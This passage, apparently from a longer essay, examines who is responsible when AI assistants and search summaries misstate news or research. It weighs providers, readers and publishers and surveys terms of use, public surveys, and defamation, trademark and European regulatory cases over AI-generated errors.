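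But they accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, so their objection applies to judging a whole model, and much less to a complaint that one answer misquoted one article. The comparison with newspapers also supports some responsibility for providers. Newspapers are free to choose what they print, but readers still expect them to correct a false quotation. A company that wanted the same freedom would have trouble explaining why it should not also accept the duties that come with it. The groups describe AI output as the product of developers' expressive choices, whereas OpenAI's terms of use state that incorrect output "does not represent OpenAI's views".

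### The reader

Companies warn users that assistants make mistakes and usually provide links for checking the summaries. An adult who knows about a risk and skips an easy precaution is at least partly responsible for the consequences. The companies' terms of use go further and make the user responsible for nearly everything.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, require users to agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". Users must also "evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, and accept the risk of using it. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

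OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same clause on accuracy, but in them OpenAI also promises "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable, and applies the $100 limit only to business use. Europeans use the same kind of product, so the difference probably reflects consumer law rather than what the technology can do.

Microsoft (2025) warned in its October terms that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. According to Thurrott's *Are You Not Entertained?*, Microsoft called this "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing and said the next update would change it. More importantly, Microsoft also says in those terms that Copilot's sources may be unreliable, that it doesn't control what Copilot finds on the internet, and that users who publish or share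 a response are "solely responsible".

Google's warnings are shorter. In its health disclaimer for AI Overviews, Google advises people to consult a professional and adds, "AI responses may include mistakes." The Irish Examiner reports that people had to click "Show more" to reach it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) describes a larger notice that Google was testing that November, which included the words "Double-check important information".

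Companies offer these assistants as a way to avoid reading the sources, which weakens the case for blaming readers who don't check them. Checking isn't easy either, as the broadcasters' journalists found. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones. If an assistant marked a particular figure as doubtful, a reader who ignored the mark would deserve more of the blame.

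Errors harm some people who never agreed to any terms of use. For example, ChatGPT's error about the Peter Sullivan case was unfair to Merseyside Police, regardless of any warning beneath the answer.

Readers still have some responsibility, which grows with the stakes and with what they do with the summary. Someone who believes an incorrect figure has done little wrong, but someone who posts it to thousands of followers without checking has helped spread it. The broadcasters also give readers a role, since they wrote their toolkit partly to improve media literacy.

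### The publisher or researcher

A summary can be wrong because of its sources. A newspaper may print a false report, or a researcher may present results too favorably in an abstract. A publisher that blocks AI crawlers may leave an assistant with worse pages to draw on. Authors now know that many people will read only a summary of their work, which gives them another reason to state results and limitations clearly.

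The BBC's first audit found significant issues of some kind in most AI answers, but significant issues with accuracy in fewer than a third. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) incorrectly reported that the audit had found significant inaccuracies in most answers. An assistant that summarized this article faithfully would misinform its user, and the mistake would be the journalist's.

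Bad sources can't explain the errors that assistants add, such as the misattributions in browser summaries or the invented quotations in *The Washington Post*'s podcast.

Blocking is also a weak reason to blame publishers. A newspaper that sells its journalism has no obvious duty to give it to a company that may take its readers, and an assistant that lacks a good source can tell the user so. The case for blaming a public broadcaster is stronger, because its job is to reach the whole population. Roa Powell of IPPR called it "a warning sign" that Britain's most trusted news source could disappear from AI answers. Powell proposed making AI companies pay fairly and follow clear rules, although the BBC's own block probably caused its absence from ChatGPT.

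### Whom the public blames

Ponsford reports that in the BBC's 2025 survey of 2,000 British adults, 36% thought AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, 31% thought the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules, and 23% thought news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name. But 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The gap between 23% and 35% suggests that people's answers depend partly on how the question is worded. ASIS International reports that people in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible.

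Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on an online survey of 2,000 people in Britain, found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still held media brands directly responsible. The survey covered AI in the media generally. Holding a newspaper responsible for its own use of AI is easier to justify than blaming it for what ChatGPT wrote.

Further results from the AOP's 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain suggest why outlets share the blame (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*).

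| Reader's view of the cited source | Trust in the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Completely trusted | More than 90% |
| Neither trusted nor distrusted | About 25% |
| Completely distrusted | About 10% |

If people behave as they told Ipsos, a respected outlet's name makes an answer more convincing, even when the outlet would have rejected the answer. The AOP has an interest in this result because it helps publishers argue that AI companies should pay them. The BBC also benefits from evidence that AI errors damage news organizations.

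Opinion polls can't establish who deserves blame, but they can show whose reputation is likely to suffer. If these answers are a good guide, an outlet can lose trust over an error it didn't make, while the provider gains credibility from the outlet's name. The provider then has less reason to fix the error than if it suffered all the harm itself, which is another reason to hold it responsible.

### Three cases

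Suppose an assistant credits a quotation about the Harwick footbridge to the *Courier*, which never printed it. The provider can't blame its sources because none of them contains the quotation. It could also have caught the error easily by having a program search the retrieved article for the exact words. Translated quotations would need a more careful check, but an assistant could paraphrase whenever it couldn't confirm the wording. The *Courier* did nothing wrong, even if it blocks crawlers, because an assistant that can't read an article shouldn't make up a quotation from it. A resident who believes the quotation is hardly to blame either, but a journalist who copies it into another article is, because checking quotations is part of the job.

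In another case, the *Courier* wrongly reports that the council's engineer has resigned, and the assistant summarizes the report faithfully. The newspaper is mainly responsible and should publish a correction. The provider is less responsible if the assistant attributed the claim to the *Courier*, so that readers could judge the source, than if it simply wrote "The engineer has resigned."

The provider also chooses where the assistant searches. It couldn't have known that a normally reliable local newspaper had made a mistake, but it can know that some outlets regularly publish propaganda. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) concerns a source whose record was already well known. Not knowing also becomes a weaker excuse over time. Once Wedgewood Polls had admitted inventing its data, for example, providers had a duty to stop their assistants from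 presenting the figures as real.

In the third case, a supplement slightly lowers blood pressure in a hypothetical 12-week trial of 80 adults who keep taking their usual tablets. An assistant tells a patient that the supplement lowers blood pressure. The patient stops taking the tablets and months later has a stroke.

If the researchers mentioned the tablets in their abstract, they did what they reasonably could. If they left the tablets out to make the supplement look more effective, they share the blame. The provider is responsible for its assistant dropping the condition that mattered most to this patient. A check for contradictions would have missed the problem because nothing in the sentence contradicts the trial. Google defended its health answers on similar grounds in January 2026. Gizmodo's *Google pulls some health related AI Overviews* quotes a spokesperson as saying that, in many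 instances, Google's clinicians had found that "the information was not inaccurate". That defence fails if the answer is dangerous because of the missing context.

A provider chose to answer the patient's question, though it could point out that it also told the patient to consult a professional. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis by the company Ahrefs in which 44.1% of medical searches produced an AI Overview, more than double the rate for all searches. A provider that doesn't want people to act on its health answers can show fewer of them or put the warning before the advice.

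The patient has some responsibility too, since most people know to talk to a doctor before they stop taking a prescribed medicine. The patient's share depends on what the answer led them to believe. If the assistant had mentioned that everyone in the trial stayed on their tablets, the patient would have had far less excuse for stopping theirs.

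## What courts and regulators have decided

When an AI summary contains a false statement, a court may first have to decide whose statement it is. A search engine that lists a web page is displaying someone else's words, and many countries' laws protect the search engine from most legal claims over those words. A newspaper that prints an accusation is generally responsible for it, even if it is repeating a source. A company that provides AI summaries resembles both, because its model writes the sentences but takes many of the facts from other people's pages.

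### Defamation and Section 230

Defamation is a false statement about a person or company, made to someone else, that damages the subject's reputation. In the United States, the claimant must also prove fault. Private individuals usually have to show at least negligence, which means that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Public figures have to show "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

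Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The law therefore protects a forum when a user posts a lie, but not when the forum's own staff write one.

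If an assistant invents an accusation, it is hard to identify another provider that created it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect material an AI system generates itself. The case for protection is stronger when an assistant quotes a false newspaper report word for word. A faithful paraphrase falls in between, since the accusation came from the newspaper and the wording from the model. So far, courts have decided the main defamation cases about chatbots on other grounds.

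### The case OpenAI won

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. As Tedone recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

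On 19 May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, knew the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Second, Walters had not proved fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce made-up statements. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters also counted as a public figure and had no evidence of actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified without challenge that the company had made great efforts to reduce such errors. Third, Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

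The case was so weak that it settles little. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if warnings alone could defeat a claim, bringing such cases would be pointless. But the court did not rely on warnings alone. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to both the warnings and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the answer. Someone who believes an AI search summary they did not ask for is in a very different position.

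Goldman also objects to judging care by industry standards, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets them. OpenAI will therefore probably always meet them, while smaller companies may not.

### A solar company's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a much stronger case. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company's staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told them that Google searches had brought up claims that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued it.

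Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview made the accusation and cited several pages, none of which contained it. One customer allegedly withdrew from a $150,000 contract because of what Google showed, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that it was false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

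According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River's libel claim against Google is stronger than its predecessors because the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of financial losses. If so, it would need to prove only negligence. It also has customers who believed the summary.

No court has yet tested the defamation allegations, as far as the published rulings show. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

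### Two claims that survived Google's objections

James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025, Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited Wikipedia for the life sentence. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. In the series, Keene tries to get a confession from Larry Hall, a prisoner serving a life sentence, so the system may have combined information about the two men.

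Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because they carry warnings, the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the claim proceed. He treated the presence of a warning as a disputed fact that the court could not settle so early in the case.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene filed a revised complaint on 14 October. It adds statements from June to September 2026, including another about a life sentence. The dates matter because Keene has to prove actual malice. He says he first complained to Google in May 2025 and that the company privately apologized. If so, Google can hardly claim it was unaware of the problem, but knowing about an old error doesn't mean it knew a new answer was false.

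The conservative activist Robby Starbuck makes a similar argument in his lawsuit against Google. In 2023, he complained publicly that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. Google's legal department received two letters from him in July and August 2025. The lawsuit lists 22 later statements by Google's AI products, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

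On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the defamation claim in the Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Judge Adams therefore did not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck.

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot's own responses. These allegedly included claims that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, routinely made false statements about him. Adams replied that the chatbot might have been right on these points, and that the evidence could be examined later. This part of the case looks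 weak, because a language model can produce a precise number without any record of it.

The letters may be stronger evidence. A language model has no state of mind that a court could examine, so Starbuck must eventually prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. Adams thought the letters might have identified the same false statements, reached those people, and led to no correction.

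Adams also gave two reasons why the Georgia decision did not help Google. First, the Georgia court ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence, including evidence of the warnings Riehl had seen, but in Google's case nobody had yet shown which warnings users saw. Second, Delaware law doesn't require proof that the person who received a statement believed it.

The most basic question, whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, is still open. Google assumed that it can, for the purposes of its motion only, and Adams took no position. Google's three objections concerned publication, actual malice and damages, and it did not rely on Section 230.

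Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta, and the two sides settled it in August 2025. Starbuck then advised the company on AI bias. The settlement does not set a precedent for other courts or establish that the allegations were true.

### Invented articles under real names

A publisher may have a trademark claim if its name appears on text it didn't write. American law prohibits using a name in a way likely to confuse people about where a product comes from. It also protects famous names against uses that harm their reputation.

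The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, sued Perplexity in October 2024. Most of their complaint concerns copyright, but they also allege that Perplexity attributes invented text to them. In one of their examples, Perplexity reproduced two paragraphs of a *Post* article about a dispute between the congressman Jim Jordan and a European commissioner, then added five paragraphs that were not in the article. In August 2025, a judge in New York refused to dismiss the case or move it to another court. The ruling concerned where the case belonged and did not decide whether Perplexity had misused the publishers' trademarks.

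In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss trademark claims against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Publishers including *The Guardian*, Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* alleged that its model produced fake articles under their names. When asked for a *Guardian* article about survivors of the attack on Israel's Nova music festival, the model allegedly mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. The publishers still had to prove their claims, but the decision shows that a court can treat misattribution as more than an ordinary factual error.

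This remedy protects the publisher's name and benefits readers only indirectly. It works better against whole fake articles, which readers can easily mistake for the publisher's work, than against misstatements of a publisher's position. For example, Gemini wrongly counted the broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, but few readers would have thought that SVT had written the answer.

### German courts and AI statements

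German courts have gone further in treating AI output as the provider's own statement. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against xAI, the maker of Grok. Grok had posted that Campact, a campaigning organization that relies on donations, received taxpayers' money, and the court treated the claim as xAI's own.

The Munich Regional Court applied similar reasoning on 28 May 2026, when it held Google liable for defamation in its AI Overviews. The search summaries had linked two publishing companies to fraud, with claims that one of them lured customers into "subscription traps" and kept changing its name. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search in February produced much the same accusations as one in January, although the companies had sent Google a formal legal warning in between.

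The court prohibited Google from repeating the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected some of the companies' requests. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's main arguments:

- AI Overviews use their own words.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- Treating them as ordinary search results would leave the victims of invented statements without a remedy.

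The third argument is easy to understand from the victim's perspective, because if no web page contains the accusation, the victim has no author to sue and no page to have taken down. The first argument is broader than the second, since it could also cover an overview that accurately rewords a false article.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor reported for DW that the Munich court rejected this because the overview was a complete statement that readers could understand without opening the links. The court also found nothing in the overview to suggest that it was unreliable. The Georgia court had given much more weight to warnings, but its case concerned one well-informed user, while the Munich court was considering the general public.

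Fault also matters less in Germany, where a claimant can obtain an injunction without proving that the company knew a statement was false or was careless. Damages generally do require fault. An injunction is a limited remedy because it only bars particular claims from being made in the future. A model writes new sentences for each search, so Google may have to block many wordings of one accusation.

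Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the false claims as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual. The theory has some precedent. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google's autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google was liable only after learning of a violation. A higher court could rule the same way on AI Overviews. Google announced in June that it would appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026), and the ruling was not final at that point.

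In September 2025, a Frankfurt court ruled on a doctors' association's complaint about an AI Overview on penis enlargement surgery, which the association considered medically wrong. The association sued under competition law, arguing that Google was abusing its dominance in search to the disadvantage of doctors who publish health information. The court rejected the request because it did not consider the overview false when read as a whole, but it accepted that a false overview could, in principle, break competition law. That reasoning would give some of Google's rivals, but not the patients who read the overview, a claim over an error that defames nobody.

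### Three European laws

The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, protects companies that host or transmit information their users provide. According to the editors' headnotes to the Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), Google could not use these protections because the overviews were its own content. Another court could interpret the Act differently, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning for every member state.

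The Act also requires the largest search engines to assess and reduce risks to public health, elections and public debate. In March 2024, the European Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI in their search engines, including false output. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. However, the Act contains no general duty to give accurate answers, so a single wrong summary would not normally break it.

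The AI Act sets accuracy requirements only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Systems that summarize news or research for the public are not in that category. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Organizations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither disclosure rule requires summaries to be accurate.

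The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software, so AI systems count as products. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses.

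It is unclear whether a wrong answer makes an assistant defective. The directive's introductory text excludes information as such, including the content of media files and e-books. In 2021, the Court of Justice applied the earlier directive to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

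AI companies can argue that a chatbot's answer is information, like a newspaper article. An injured user could reply that the fault lies in the software that generated the answer, and that an ordinary newspaper has no equivalent software. The European Commission also proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Publishers' control over AI search

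Publishers have also tried to use competition law to control what Google does with their work. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta has rejected several of these claims. In March 2026, he dismissed a case brought by the owners of local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) explains that the owners lacked standing to sue and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news.

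Mehta ruled for Google again at the end of September, this time against the education company Chegg and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*. They had complained that AI Overviews reduced visits to their websites. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that Mehta found their claims rested on an "expectation" of how Google would behave rather than an agreement with it. None of these rulings concerned the accuracy of AI Overviews.

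In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the authority impose rules on how Google treats other businesses. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search results. It also proposed that Google take practical steps to attribute publishers' content properly in AI answers, though the proposal would not require Google to describe an article correctly.

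The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing access to Google Search. Opening an investigation does not mean the Commission has found a violation. The inquiry concerns payment and market power, so a decision against Google would not necessarily make its summaries more accurate.

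### Harms with and without a remedy

The available remedies depend on whom an error harms and how, and much less on how far the summary departs from its source.

| Harm | Possible remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A false accusation against a person or company | Defamation claim in the US, injunction in Germany | Proving fault in the US, a possible reversal on appeal in Germany |
| Invented text under a publisher's name | Trademark claim | Proving likely confusion or harm to a famous name |
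| Use of articles against the publisher's wishes | Action by British or European competition authorities | Rules on payment and control don't require accuracy |
| Injury after following wrong health advice | Negligence claim, or possibly the new EU directive | Courts may treat the answer as information, not as a defective product |
| A false belief about news or research that defames and injures nobody | Apparently none for the individual reader | No general legal right to an accurate summary |

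American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for injuries caused by bad information. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked. The court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. An AI provider differs from that publisher, which had not written the book, because the provider's own system writes the answer. The patient who stopped taking blood pressure tablets because of an incomplete summary could cite that difference, but would also have to prove that the summary caused the stroke.

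Even some errors that damage a reputation have no legal remedy. In England, governmental bodies can't sue for defamation, so Merseyside Police probably had no remedy for ChatGPT's false account of the Peter Sullivan investigation, although an officer named in an answer might be able to sue.

Consumer law gives regulators some power over how companies describe their products. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed an investigation of DeepSeek after the company agreed to give users clearer warnings about invented answers. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's claims that its software had an extremely low error rate. The software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures.

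Both cases concerned what the companies had told their customers about accuracy. A company that was honest about its product's inaccuracy would face little risk from this kind of enforcement. If its assistant reported a trial of 80 adults as a general medical fact, or gave an outdated number of NATO members, a reader who believed it would usually have no legal claim. A voter who missed a registration deadline because of a chatbot would have suffered a more serious loss, but that loss is hard to value in money, and none of these laws clearly covers it.
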